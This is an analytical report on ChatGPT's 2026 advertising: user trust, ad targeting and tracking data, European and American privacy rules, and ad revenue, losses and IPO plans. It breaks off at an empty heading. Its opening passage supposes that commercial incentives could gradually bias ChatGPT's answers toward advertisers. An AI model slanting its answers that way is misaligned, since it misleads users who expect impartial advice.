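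OpenAI's argument about trust works only if people find out. Few of the book readers did, so a scandal would more likely start with a leak, a lawsuit or an audit than with users' own suspicions. Paid recommendations would be hard to keep secret because salespeople and thousands of advertisers would have to know about them. If training gradually changed the answers, there would be no contracts and perhaps no single decision to expose. The argument is therefore a convincing reason to doubt that OpenAI would secretly sell recommendations, but a much weaker reason to doubt that its incentives would gradually change ChatGPT's answers.

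Forrester's *What Consumers Actually Think About Ads In ChatGPT* argues that after Altman's reversal on ads, people have no strong reason to trust OpenAI to stick to its new rules. Altman had never promised to keep ads out, so a better precedent is OpenAI's ban on ads near sensitive topics, which it narrowed within months. Forrester also points out that Anthropic could reverse its position on ads too.

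### Do users still trust ChatGPT?

On March 26, OpenAI reported that ads had "no impact on consumer trust metrics" and that users rarely dismissed them. On August 31, it wrote that its measures of trust, relevance and overall experience had "remained strong". The second claim is weaker, because a measure can fall slightly and still be strong. OpenAI hasn't published the figures behind either statement or explained what it asked users.

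The March result also came early, when fewer than a fifth of eligible Americans saw an ad on a given day. If trust had fallen by 5 points among 17% of users and stayed the same among the rest, the average would have dropped by less than 1 point, which is easy to miss. Comparing people who saw ads with similar people who didn't would give much better evidence, but OpenAI hasn't said whether it has done this.

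Low dismissal rates are weak evidence of approval, because users have to open an ad's menu to hide it but can ignore it without any effort. Click-through rates of under 1% suggest that most people neither click the ads nor remove them.

There is little independent evidence to compare with OpenAI's. *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (2026) includes a survey from April 2025, before ChatGPT had ads. Trust and objectivity were the most common concern about ads in AI answers, raised in more than 37.5% of the written responses, and about a fifth worried about false claims. The survey had only 48 participants, so it is more useful for identifying people's worries than for estimating how many people share them. Forrester expected only 6% of people to switch to a paid plan because of the ads, and thought heavy users would stay because they had built their habits around ChatGPT.

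ChatGPT grew from about 800 million weekly users in late 2025 to more than 1 billion by the end of August 2026. It might have grown faster without ads, and for most of that time it showed them in only a few countries. People can also keep using a product they trust less than before, especially when it is free and they are used to it.

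## What user data do the ads rely on, and what rules apply?

OpenAI chooses ChatGPT ads by analyzing the current conversation. For people who have ad personalization on, it can also use their past chats, ChatGPT's memories of them and their earlier responses to ads. Advertisers can't read the conversations, but they can send OpenAI purchase records and customer lists. In most of Europe, OpenAI launched ads without personalization and says it will ask for consent before adding it.

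### Signals from inside ChatGPT

The ads system uses the current chat and basic context, such as the user's general location and language, when personalization is off. OpenAI says the system can also use past chats, memories, and the ads a person has clicked or hidden if personalization is on.

Suppose the Scottish walker later asks ChatGPT for a soup recipe. They might see a grocery ad if personalization is off, but if it is on, the system could use the earlier chat about leaking boots to show the boot shop's ad instead.

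Memory could also affect ads indirectly. If ChatGPT remembers that a user has a dog, it might suggest a dog-friendly inn, and an ads system that processed this reply would receive information about the dog without accessing the memory itself. OpenAI lists "personalized model responses" only among the signals it uses when personalization is on, so turning personalization off should prevent this.

It is less clear how much of ChatGPT's memory the ads can use. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, memory can include past chats, uploaded files, and content from connected apps such as Gmail. OpenAI's ads FAQ mentions memories and recent chats but doesn't explain whether a detail from someone's email could influence an ad.

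OpenAI keeps ads out of conversations about a user's own sensitive health conditions, but it doesn't say in the FAQ whether it uses those conversations to personalize ads elsewhere. If it does, someone who discussed a diabetes diagnosis could see an ad for sugar-free food below a recipe the next day. There is no public evidence that this has happened.

### Default settings by country

| Location | Personalized ads |
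|---|---|
| United States | Reportedly on by default at launch |
| United Kingdom | Only with the user's consent |
| European Economic Area and Switzerland | Not available at launch, consent required later |
| Other countries | Vary by country and user settings |

The evidence for the American default is weak. It comes from Intelligibberish's *ChatGPT Now Has Ads. Here's What That Actually Means for Your Privacy* (2026), a blog post published the day after the test began. OpenAI's help page shows the controls with personalization and past chats both switched on, which is consistent with the post but doesn't prove it.

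OpenAI added 31 European markets in August, the same number as the 30 countries of the European Economic Area plus Switzerland. It told users there by email that ads would not be personalized at first, PPC Land reported. Pogorelec (2026) writes in *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about* that users will see a prompt before personalized ads begin, and those who decline will keep getting ads based on the current topic, their general location and their type of device.

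OpenAI's help page doesn't list the defaults for other countries, so a user in Japan or Brazil has to check the settings.

### What each control does

Several of ChatGPT's settings affect ads, and their names can be misleading.

| Control | What it stops | What continues |
|---|---|---|
| Past chats and memory (off) | Use of past chats and memories to choose ads | Ads based on the current chat and, if personalization is on, ad history |
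| Personalize ads (off) | Use of other chats, ad history and saved topics | Ads based on the current chat |
| Delete ads data | Use of the ad history and topics collected so far | Ads, and the chats themselves |
| Temporary Chat | All ads in that chat | Ads in other chats |
| Ad-free option on the Free plan | All ads | ChatGPT with tighter limits |
| Marketing Privacy (off) | Sharing of data to promote OpenAI on other sites | Ads in ChatGPT |

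OpenAI stops using deleted ads data to choose ads before it removes the data from its servers, which can take up to 30 days. Deleting the data doesn't turn off personalization, so users who don't want OpenAI to collect new ad history for targeting also need to change that setting.

None of the personalization controls stops OpenAI from analyzing the current chat for ads. A Free user who objects to that has to accept the tighter limits of the ad-free option, use Temporary Chats or pay for Plus.

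### Why advertisers can't read the chats that OpenAI uses to choose ads

OpenAI uses users' chats to choose ads, but advertisers cannot read those chats because OpenAI does the matching itself. For example, a boot shop gives OpenAI an ad and some context hints, and OpenAI's software compares them with a walker's conversation without showing it to the shop.

Afterward, the shop gets totals for its campaign, such as 10,000 impressions, 100 clicks and $300 spent. OpenAI promises that advertisers never receive a user's chats, memories, name, email address, precise location or IP address. That promise doesn't limit what OpenAI itself can learn from the same conversation.

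The shop can still learn something about a person who clicks its ad, because OpenAI lets advertisers add tracking labels to their links. The shop could use one label for its ad about extra-wide boots and another for its ad about winter boots. A visitor who arrives with the first label has probably been talking to ChatGPT about wide feet. The label is the same for everyone who clicks that ad, so it doesn't contain anything the walker wrote. But the shop also sees the walker's IP address once they reach its website, and if they buy something, it can connect the ad to their name.

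This hardly matters for boots, but it matters more for a lender that writes one ad for people consolidating credit card debt and another for people renovating a kitchen. Search ads create the same problem, though a detailed conversation may allow finer distinctions than a short search. When the test began, OpenAI said it would build guardrails "to prevent narrow ads targeting", but it didn't specify how broad an audience has to be.

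People can also choose to give an advertiser information. If someone messages a business through an ad, the business sees those messages but not their original conversation with ChatGPT.

### Customer lists

Advertisers can upload their own data to OpenAI to create custom audiences. Suppose the boot shop uploads the email addresses of 5,000 past customers, and 2,000 of them belong to ChatGPT users who can see ads. The shop can then aim a campaign at those 2,000 people. OpenAI promises not to give advertisers names or email addresses, so the shop shouldn't find out which of its customers use ChatGPT.

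Someone who gave the shop an email address for a receipt two years ago could therefore see its ads partly because of that purchase. Turning off personalization may not prevent this. OpenAI says that with the setting off, it won't use other chats, ad history or topics, but it doesn't mention customer lists. It counts advertisers' "targeting selections" among the ordinary signals for choosing an ad.

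European users have clearer protection. OpenAI's *Europe privacy policy* (2026) classifies using advertisers' information to choose more relevant ads as personalized advertising, which requires consent. On that reading, OpenAI should not use an advertiser's customer list to choose ads for a European who declines.

### What advertisers' websites send back

OpenAI may use purchases reported through the pixel and the Conversions API to choose ads as well as measure them. Its European policy gives purchases from advertisers as an example of data it could receive, and one of its listed purposes is to show Free and Go users "more relevant ads."

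Although the pixel scrambles customers' email addresses, OpenAI can still check whether those customers are among its own users. The same address always produces the same scrambled code, so OpenAI can scramble its users' addresses in the same way and look for matches.

Clicking an ad leaves a cookie that lasts 720 hours, or 30 days, according to AI Beat. In September, Buchodi, the researcher who had recorded ChatGPT's ad traffic, described another cookie that doesn't depend on a click. Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT Users Could Be Tracked Across Websites Through OpenAI's New Ad Cookie* (2026) explains how this cookie, called __obi, works:

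1. When someone opens ChatGPT in a browser, the browser creates a random identifier. For a logged-in user, OpenAI's server issues a signed message that ties the identifier to the account.
2. OpenAI stores the identifier in a cookie on its own domain for one year.
3. When the person later visits a shop that uses OpenAI's pixel, the browser can send the cookie back to OpenAI, along with details such as the product on the page.

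The browser sends the cookie to OpenAI when it downloads the pixel's code, before that code can run. The code has a mode for sending data without cookies, but OpenAI has already received the cookie's identifier before that mode can take effect.

Buchodi also found that the pixel collected personal details that shops had not deliberately passed to it. It took them from forms, page text and tag managers, which are programs that websites use to run several trackers at once. Of the 940 events Buchodi classified, 685 (73%) contained details gathered this way. Current versions of the pixel collect email addresses and phone numbers. One version also collected names and locations until OpenAI restricted it on August 27.

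Buchodi did not see OpenAI connect anyone's browsing to their ChatGPT account, because that step would happen on OpenAI's servers. The design makes the connection possible, and OpenAI has no other obvious reason to tie the identifier to an account. But this doesn't prove that OpenAI uses the browsing data to choose ads. Safari and Firefox block or isolate most cookies of this kind by default, so the tracking would work better in other browsers.

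### OpenAI's ads for its own products

OpenAI also shares some user data to advertise ChatGPT elsewhere, such as on Instagram. This is separate from the ads that businesses buy in ChatGPT, although news coverage often treats the two together.

OpenAI changed its US privacy policy on April 30 to disclose that it receives purchase data from advertisers and shares cookie and device identifiers with marketing partners, according to The Keyword. The Decoder's *ChatGPT now tracks users for ads by default* reports that OpenAI also shares email addresses. WIRED found the sharing switched on for two free accounts but not for paying users. OpenAI spokesperson Taya Christianson said the company doesn't share chat content.

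OpenAI says it never sells user data to advertisers. Separately, it shares identifiers for its own marketing, which it acknowledges counts as "targeted advertising" under some American state laws. Users can opt out of this sharing with the Marketing Privacy setting.

### Consent under European privacy law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires a company to have a legal basis for each use of personal data. One basis is the user's consent, and another is the company's "legitimate interests", which must outweigh the effect on the user's rights. A company that relies on legitimate interests doesn't have to ask users first, but they can object.

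OpenAI had little choice but to ask for consent to personalize ads in Europe, because Meta had spent years trying to avoid doing so and failed. Digiday's *OpenAI builds offerings on consent as it expands ChatGPT ads to Europe* describes how Meta first argued that personalized ads were part of its contract with users. Regulators rejected this and fined it €390 million in January 2023. Meta then cited legitimate interests as its legal basis, but that argument also failed after a ruling by the EU's top court in July. Within weeks, Norway banned Meta from personalizing ads without consent, and regulators extended the ban across the bloc in October.

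Its European policy, dated August 24, the day ads began in Germany, Austria and Switzerland, uses different legal bases for different activities.

| Activity | Legal basis |
|---|---|
| Personalized ads | Consent |
| Generic ads, based on the current chat, location, time of day and device type | Legitimate interests |
| Measuring ads and reporting to advertisers | Legitimate interests |

Digiday and PPC Land disagree about whether the June version of the policy covered personalized ads. The August version clearly covers them and also gives OpenAI's justification for generic ads.

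The legal basis for the generic ads is less certain. Digiday describes contextual ads as ones served without personal data, but OpenAI's policy lists the context of the current chat among the personal data it processes for them. *ChatGPT-Werbung* (Cornelißen, 2026), a close reading of the policy, points out that the legal bases it gives are OpenAI's own view and that no regulator or court had assessed them. The argument for legitimate interests is stronger here than it was for Meta, since OpenAI can show someone an ad for boots during a conversation about hiking without building a profile of them. But people tell ChatGPT far more than a website usually learns from the page they are reading.

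The GDPR gives extra protection to data about health, religion, political opinions, sexual orientation and several other subjects. A company cannot process this data on the basis of legitimate interests alone, and usually needs explicit consent. OpenAI's rules against ads in sensitive conversations help it comply, but they may not be enough, because ordinary shopping questions, such as a request for a caterer for a same-sex wedding or a hotel near a mosque, can also reveal protected information.

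Clara Westbrook, a privacy lawyer at Arbor Law, told Digiday that the arrangement could leave people feeling "pressured to go onto a paid plan". Her objection applies more to ads in general than to consent, since users who refuse personalization keep the same plan and see generic ads. Free users can also remove ads without paying if they accept lower limits. Digiday reported that OpenAI declined to comment.

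OpenAI Ireland Limited is responsible for users' data in the EEA and Switzerland, so Ireland's Data Protection Commission would normally lead an EU investigation. On December 4, the commission published a statement about AI companies, *DPC statement on AI agents* (2026). It concerns agents and model training, names no company and doesn't discuss ads.

Another European inquiry followed a study of tracking on chatbots generally, not of ChatGPT ads. Spain's data protection authority sought an EU review after researchers at IMDEA, a Spanish research institute, found that six of nine chatbots passed chat titles or links to trackers, according to Rijo (2026), in *6 of 9 AI chatbots pass chat titles or links to trackers*.

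### ChatGPT under the Digital Services Act

On August 31, the day OpenAI announced its $1 billion run rate, the EU designated ChatGPT a "very large online search engine" under the Digital Services Act (DSA), its law on online services. The threshold is 45 million monthly users in the EU. ChatGPT's search function had 159.1 million, according to *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026).

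The designation was not a finding that OpenAI had broken the law. The European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act* gives the company until January 2027 to meet the additional duties. Vermeulen and Lemoine identify two that directly affect ads:

- OpenAI must consider its advertising system when it assesses the risks that ChatGPT poses to society.
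- It must publish a searchable archive of its ads.

The DSA requires an ad archive to include each ad, who paid for it, when it ran, how many people it reached and the main criteria for targeting them. OpenAI has to keep each ad in the archive for a year after it last appears. Outsiders could for the first time count advertisers in the EU without relying on panels or OpenAI's own totals, though the archive won't show which conversations led to the ads.

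Approved researchers will also be able to request data from OpenAI to study serious risks. That could help them investigate whether ads affect ChatGPT's answers.

The DSA's bans on ads that use profiles of minors or profiles based on sensitive data may not apply to ChatGPT, because they cover "online platforms", which the law treats separately from search engines. OpenAI's policies still bar ads from minors' accounts, and the GDPR still restricts the use of sensitive data.

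ChatGPT is also only partly a search engine, since many answers don't use the web. Vermeulen and Lemoine think the designation covers the service without separating its functions, but they consider it an open question whether the EU will ever designate the chat function itself. If OpenAI argued that the archive only had to include ads below answers based on web searches, it could leave out a large share of its ads.

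### Rules in the United Kingdom and India

The United Kingdom has its own version of the GDPR, and OpenAI's European privacy policy applies there too. When ads launched in June, Digiday reported that OpenAI would rely on consent for personalized ads and show generic ones to people who declined. The DSA doesn't apply in the UK, so it won't require OpenAI to publish an archive of British ads.

The Keyword noted at the time that nobody had tested how the Information Commissioner's Office, the British privacy regulator, would view using past chats and memory to target ads. British users may be among the first in Europe to raise the question, because OpenAI has delayed personalized ads in the EEA and Switzerland but not in the UK.

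India passed its Digital Personal Data Protection Act in 2023, but most of the duties it places on companies had not taken effect when ChatGPT ads arrived in August. Those duties begin in May 2027 under the timetable the government set in November 2025. The law relies mainly on consent and has no broad equivalent of legitimate interests, so OpenAI may then need permission even for ads based on the current chat. The law also bans targeted advertising to anyone under 18.

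### American law and the state investigation

The United States has no general federal privacy law. OpenAI's main legal risk there comes from its own promises, because the Federal Trade Commission and state attorneys general can take action against deceptive business practices. For example, if OpenAI promised not to give advertisers users' chats and then did, they could sue it for misleading people even if no privacy law banned the sharing. Some states, including California, also let residents opt out of having their data shared for certain kinds of targeted advertising.

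In June 2026, a coalition of state attorneys general opened an investigation of OpenAI that covers its advertising. HNGN's *A coalition of state attorneys general is investigating OpenAI over ChatGPT* (2026) reported that New York had subpoenaed OpenAI for records about advertising, user data and protections for minors. OpenAI said it was cooperating. *State Attorneys General Launch Investigation Into OpenAI* (Mitchell, 2026), citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that the states were also interested in how OpenAI handles health information.

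Ads are one of several subjects in the investigation. A subpoena doesn't mean that the states have found wrongdoing, and they don't appear to have announced any findings about the ads. The questions about health data and advertising could overlap if investigators ask whether OpenAI uses past conversations about a person's health to personalize ads in later ones.

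## How does advertising fit OpenAI's revenue and its plans to go public?

Ads grew from about 2.5% of OpenAI's revenue in late August to about 4% by late November, but they would cover only a small part of the company's losses even if they cost nothing to run. OpenAI has postponed its initial public offering and now expects it in the first half of 2027.

### The four revenue lines

In its August announcement, OpenAI described ads as one part of a business that also includes consumer subscriptions, enterprise products and usage-based APIs.

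| Revenue line | Who pays | What raises revenue | Main costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer subscriptions | People on Go, Plus and Pro | More subscribers, more expensive plans | Computing for their chats |
| Enterprise products | Companies and other organizations | More staff accounts, heavier use of AI agents | Computing, sales and support |
| APIs | Developers who build on OpenAI's models | More use, higher prices | Computing, roughly in proportion to use |
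| Ads | Advertisers | More impressions, higher prices | Computing for free chats, running and selling the ads |

A ChatGPT Plus subscriber pays $20 a month however much they use it, so heavy users can cost OpenAI more than they pay. API customers pay for what they use, but each extra request also needs more computing. With ads, OpenAI can earn more from the same computing, because putting an ad below a reply ChatGPT has already written costs very little.

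OpenAI's revenue has depended heavily on how many chips it can run. Slashdot's *OpenAI CFO Says Annualized Revenue Crosses $20 Billion In 2025* quotes a Reuters report that OpenAI's computing capacity rose from 0.6 gigawatts in 2024 to 1.9 in 2025, while annualized revenue rose from $6 billion to $20 billion. Revenue was therefore about $10 billion per gigawatt in both years. Showing more ads to the same free users could raise that figure.

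Businesses now provide at least half of OpenAI's revenue. Their share was more than 40% in March, according to Benzinga's *OpenAI Annualized Revenue Tops $40 Billion Ahead of $1 Trillion IPO Push*. In early November, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told a technology conference that businesses supplied most of it (Kitson, 2026, *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027*). A week later, 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收首次达到100亿美元* (2026) reported an even split between business and consumer revenue. It isn't clear which half includes ads, since businesses pay for them and consumers see them. If OpenAI counts ads as consumer revenue, $2 billion from ads would be about 8% of the consumer half.

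### What share of revenue comes from ads?

| Date in 2026 | Ads run rate | Company run rate | Ads' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late March | $100 million | $24 billion | 0.4% |
| Late August | $1 billion | About $40 billion | 2.5% |
| Late November | $2 billion | About $50 billion | 4% |

News reports disagreed slightly about OpenAI's revenue run rate in the summer. On August 14, Semafor's *OpenAI annual revenue set to top $40 billion* (2026) cited Bloomberg for a run rate just under $40 billion, while Benzinga reported that it had already passed that mark. OpenAI's later results support a mid-August figure close to $40 billion, because its third-quarter revenue was $10 billion and mid-August was the middle of the quarter. By August 31 the run rate was probably somewhat higher, perhaps $44 billion, which would put ads at 2.3% of the total.

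The $1 billion in annualized ad revenue is 3.7% of OpenAI's second-quarter sales pace of $26.8 billion a year, based on $6.7 billion for the quarter. This share looks larger because it compares ads at the end of August with sales from before the company's summer growth. The $3 billion pace after Cyber Monday would be 6% of $50 billion, though the shopping holiday inflated it.

OpenAI's actual ad sales were smaller than these run rates might imply. If ads grew at a steady percentage rate between the published milestones, they brought in about $55 million in the second quarter and $200 million in the third, which would be 2% of third-quarter revenue. Ads would have supplied about $150 million of the $3.3 billion increase in revenue between the two quarters, or less than 5%.

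Most of the growth therefore came from sources other than ads. The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter* attributes the rebound to demand for newer models and enterprise products. Benzinga, summarizing Bloomberg in August, listed ads, subscriptions and coding software among the causes of faster growth. Both accounts can be right, because ads contributed only a small part of the growth.

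### Why $70 billion became $50 billion

On September 29, Axios reported that OpenAI's annualized revenue was nearing $70 billion. Nine days later, *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (Mills, 2026) gave the figure as $50 billion. The earlier figure was higher because it came from information OpenAI had given investors to make its revenue easier to compare with Anthropic's, not because OpenAI had since lost business.

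When Anthropic sells through cloud providers, it records everything the customer pays as revenue and the provider's cut as an expense, while OpenAI records only its own share of certain partner sales. Mills reports that both methods comply with American accounting rules, which depend partly on who controls the relationship with the customer.

Anthropic counts some revenue that OpenAI leaves out, such as sales through Amazon's and Google's clouds, according to *OpenAI's September annualized revenue nears $50 billion, less than previously indicated*, a Reuters report on KSL.

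The choice of method affects Anthropic's revenue much less than OpenAI's, which rose by 40% under Anthropic's method. KSL estimates that Anthropic's cloud partners keep about 16% of the sales they make, which were half of Anthropic's revenue last year. Leaving out the partners' share would lower Anthropic's revenue by 8%, within the range of 6% to 10% in Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained* (2026).

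On a consistent basis, OpenAI's annualized revenue grew by 25% in about six weeks, not the 75% suggested by comparing the $40 billion figure from August with the $70 billion figure from September. AI companies' shares fell on news of the correction, according to *AI stocks crumble on report that OpenAI's annualized revenue is much lower* (Wheatley, 2026). The accounting also changes ads' apparent share of revenue, since $2 billion is 4% of $50 billion but only 2.9% of $70 billion.

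OpenAI's run rate was still about $50 billion at the end of November, and its performance for the quarter was nearly 20% below its projections, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026). Ads probably added $600 million to $700 million to the run rate in October and November, too little to show in a figure rounded to the nearest few billion. Their share of revenue rose in those months partly because OpenAI's other revenue had almost stopped growing.

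### Do ads help or hurt subscriptions?

Ads let OpenAI earn money from people who don't subscribe. It has more than 1 billion weekly users, and 金融界 reports that over 100 million of them pay. At a pace of $2 billion a year, ads bring in roughly $2.20 a year for each of the other 900 million. Many of these people live in countries that got ads late or don't have them yet, so the average for an American is probably much higher.

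Some people may also upgrade to avoid ads. A Plus subscriber paying the American price brings in $240 a year. If ads persuaded 8.3 million free users, less than 1% of the total, to subscribe at that price, OpenAI would gain $2 billion a year in revenue, as much as it was earning from ads. However, many of them would pay lower prices outside the US, and subscribers cost more to serve.

Ads give free users less reason to upgrade than they could, because users can remove them without paying if they accept tighter limits, and Go, the cheapest upgrade, still shows ads. Forrester predicted that 6% of people would switch to a paid plan because of ads. Among the roughly 80 million Americans who were eligible to see ads in March, that would mean 4.8 million new subscribers, who would pay $1.15 billion a year if they all chose Plus.

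Go could also attract people who now pay for Plus. Someone who moves from Plus to Go pays OpenAI $144 less a year. At a hypothetical $20 per thousand impressions, OpenAI would have to show that person 7,200 ads a year, or about 20 a day, to make up the difference. If one reply in four had an ad below it, the person would have to read about 80 replies a day. Few people use ChatGPT that much, so OpenAI would usually lose revenue, though it would use somewhat less computing because Go has lower limits.

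A free user who upgrades to Go pays $96 a year and still sees ads. Excluding the cost of computing power, three such upgrades would offset the revenue lost when two people leave Plus.

So far, the number of people who pay for ChatGPT has grown strongly alongside ads. OpenAI had more than 50 million paying subscribers in March, according to Benzinga, so the later figure of over 100 million suggests the number doubled in about half a year. The comparison may not be exact, because the newer count could include accounts that employers pay for. Axios reported that OpenAI added more consumer revenue in the third quarter than in all of 2025.

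These figures make it unlikely that ads have caused a large net loss of subscribers. They don't show whether ads helped, since OpenAI also released better models and sold a cheaper plan in the United States. OpenAI could find out by comparing countries that got ads at different times. In July, for example, British users had ads and German users did not. If British users had started upgrading faster than German ones after June 6, ads would be a likely reason. OpenAI's August announcement did not include such a comparison.

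### Ads and OpenAI's losses

OpenAI spent more than $2 for every dollar of revenue in the third quarter. *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026) cites documents seen by The Wall Street Journal for the losses below. Costs are revenue plus the adjusted loss, and ad sales are the estimates above.

| | Second quarter | Third quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $6.7 billion | $10 billion |
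| Adjusted operating loss | $10.1 billion | $10.9 billion |
| Implied costs | $16.8 billion | $20.9 billion |
| Loss per dollar of revenue | $1.50 | $1.09 |
| Estimated ad revenue | $55 million | $200 million |

OpenAI lost less per dollar of revenue than in the second quarter, but its total loss grew because costs rose by $4.1 billion and revenue by only $3.3 billion.

The adjusted loss excludes the shares OpenAI gives its staff as pay. These cost $2.6 billion in the third quarter, according to 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026), and adding them brings the loss to about $13.5 billion. They probably explain most of the gap between the $10.1 billion adjusted loss for the second quarter and the $12.3 billion operating loss SiliconANGLE reported for that quarter. Neither figure measures the cash OpenAI used, since staff shares, for example, reduce profit without using cash.

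OpenAI's adjusted loss in the third quarter averaged about $118 million a day. Its estimated ad revenue for the quarter would have covered less than two days of that loss, even if every dollar had been profit. At the late November pace, ads would bring in $500 million a quarter, which is still less than 5% of the third-quarter loss.

### How profitable are the ads?

The main public clue to the ads' profit margin is OpenAI's older forecast that it would eventually keep 80 to 85% of its revenue from free users. That forecast probably included shopping commissions as well as ads.

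The margin on ads is probably high if the only costs counted are those of choosing and displaying them, but it could be low or negative if the cost of the free answers is included.

If a quarter of ChatGPT's replies had an ad and advertisers paid $20 per thousand impressions, close to the estimates for the United States, a thousand replies would bring in $5, or half a cent each. To reach an 80% margin, OpenAI could spend no more than a tenth of a cent on each reply. It hasn't published its cost per reply, which will vary widely between a one-line answer and a picture.

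Cheaper computing would therefore raise the margin even if advertisers didn't pay more. OpenAI said it had cut the cost of serving GPT-5.6, one of its models, by 20%, according to Benzinga. If a reply had cost 0.3 cents and earned 0.5 cents, that saving would raise the margin from 40% to 52%. OpenAI would still have to pay for salespeople, research and the training of new models out of what was left.

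### When will OpenAI go public?

OpenAI has repeatedly delayed its plans to go public. In June it was considering a delay to 2027 because Altman wanted a $1 trillion valuation, according to *OpenAI may delay its IPO to 2027 to chase $1tn* (Dina, 2026). *OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says* (Dina, 2026) reported that Friar told staff in August that the company would list in 2027, or sooner if growth held up. On September 15 Altman ruled out going public in 2026. By December 1 the company expected to list in the first half of 2027, according to *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (EconoTimes, 2026).

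Meanwhile, OpenAI has been raising money privately. News coverage of the $1 billion announcement often mentioned a valuation of $852 billion, which dates from March. That valuation includes the $122 billion investors put in at the time, according to the Chinese report *OpenAI 考虑 1.2 万亿美元融资，拟将首次公开募股推迟至 2027 年* from 钛媒体.

| Date in 2026 | Valuation | What it represents |
|---|---|---|
| March | $852 billion | Price in a completed funding round |
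| June | $1 trillion | Altman's reported goal for an IPO |
| September | $1.2 trillion | Investors' reported offer |
| September | $1.4 trillion | OpenAI's minimum target for a new round |
| November and December | $1.25 trillion | OpenAI's reduced target |

In September, OpenAI thought it was worth $1.5 trillion, according to *OpenAI eyes a private round at a $1.5tn valuation* (Dina, 2026). It had hoped to raise $30 billion but cut the amount to no more than $20 billion after investors showed less interest than it expected, EconoTimes reported. OpenAI had already completed $11 billion of the round, according to *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026), a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times. The round was still open on December 1, so the $1.25 trillion valuation was still a target.

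Nearly all recent figures for OpenAI's revenue and losses come from the company's statements or from leaks to reporters. An IPO would require a public prospectus with audited accounts. American rules let a company submit a draft privately, but it must publish its filing at least 15 days before it begins formally pitching the shares to investors. Anthropic disclosed third-quarter revenue of $16.96 billion and an operating loss of $567 million in its November 2 filing, Dina reported.

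A prospectus may still reveal little about ads. American accounting rules generally require separate results for a business segment once it reaches 10% of a company's revenue, profit or assets. At 4% of revenue, ads could be too small to qualify, and OpenAI might report them together with subscriptions.

### Would ads make OpenAI more valuable?

Ads provide only 4% of OpenAI's revenue, but investors have good reason to care about them because they give the company some protection if AI models become cheaper. Prices for leading American models fell by almost a quarter in about a month this summer, Benzinga reported, and OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna, one of its smaller models, by 80%. API customers can switch to a cheaper Chinese model, but that doesn't change what a new customer is worth to an advertiser. If model prices fall because computing costs fall, ads could even become more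 profitable. But ad prices can fall too, and what advertisers pay to reach ChatGPT's users has dropped sharply since February.

Google's ad business also shows how large OpenAI's could become. Google sells more than $80 billion of ads a quarter, according to The Daily Upside. At that rate, it takes a little over a day to bring in OpenAI's annualized $1 billion.

A $1.25 trillion valuation would be 25 times OpenAI's annualized revenue. At that multiple, an ad business with a $2 billion run rate would be worth $50 billion. Ads would have to bring in around $16 billion a year, eight times their late November pace, to account for the whole increase of about $400 billion in OpenAI's valuation since March. An investor might reasonably use a higher multiple for ads than for the rest of OpenAI because they are growing faster and may need less computing. But that higher multiple would depend on future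 growth, since ads have contributed very little to the company's finances so far.

Sceptics saw the August announcement as an attempt to encourage that bet. SiliconANGLE wrote that OpenAI "sought to justify its controversial decision" to show ads while under pressure to defend its valuation before an IPO. Rijo similarly wrote that OpenAI, which was preparing to sell shares, had stopped describing ads as a test and now presented them as a fourth source of revenue.

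OpenAI had reasons to want good news. In May, Bloomberg's *OpenAI CFO Sees 'Vertical Wall of Demand' for Products* (2026) reported that Friar pushed back against concerns that OpenAI had missed internal targets. She said the company was beating its plan "at the highest level" but would not say it had met every goal. Second-quarter sales then disappointed investors, and Anthropic's revenue passed OpenAI's for the first time. OpenAI chose to publish a round revenue figure for its fast-growing advertising business and left out the business's profit, its renewal rate and typical results for advertisers.

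Ads probably supplied less than 5% of the increase in OpenAI's third-quarter revenue, and Altman had never promised not to show them. Some critics have suggested otherwise, including Landymore (2026), who writes in *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* that the higher revenue "came by betraying a core promise" not to show ads.

The announcement was promotional, but there is no sign that the $1 billion figure was false. OpenAI says the figure excludes free credits, and the rapid growth in advertisers makes it plausible. The October correction is a better reason for caution, because OpenAI's annualized revenue changed by $20 billion when the accounting method changed, and the company has not said how it treats partners' fees in its ad figures.

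## Can the ad business reach OpenAI's targets?

OpenAI will almost certainly miss its ad target for 2026. It told investors to expect $2.5 billion, but the run rates it has published point to a total of $0.7 to $0.8 billion. It also looks very unlikely to reach its 2030 target of $100 billion. That would require nearly three times as many users as it had in August and about 36 times as much ad revenue per user.

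### The forecasts OpenAI showed investors

In April, Axios reported how much ad revenue OpenAI had told investors to expect each year.

| Year | Forecast ad revenue | Multiple of the previous year |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $2.5 billion | – |
| 2027 | $11 billion | 4.4 |
| 2028 | $25 billion | 2.3 |
| 2029 | $53 billion | 2.1 |
| 2030 | $100 billion | 1.9 |

The forecasts assume that OpenAI's products will have 2.75 billion weekly users by 2030. The Information reported nearly the same ad revenue forecasts, $2.4 billion for 2026 and $102 billion for 2030. It also reported that OpenAI expected total revenue of $284 billion in 2030, so ads would provide about 36%, compared with 4% in late November 2026. The Information doubted that anyone could take forecasts that far ahead seriously.

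OpenAI doesn't appear to have revised these targets publicly. In May, Axios' *OpenAI launches self-serve ad platform* (2026) gave the same figures for 2026 and 2030, and Axios repeated them on August 31. Dugan, who runs OpenAI's ad sales, declined to comment on the targets at the Cannes advertising festival in June, according to The Next Web (2026).

OpenAI may have changed its internal forecast since then, because its total revenue has fallen short of its projections. *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026) quotes a spokesperson who said advertising was "scaling rapidly" but gave no new target.

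### How much will ads earn in 2026?

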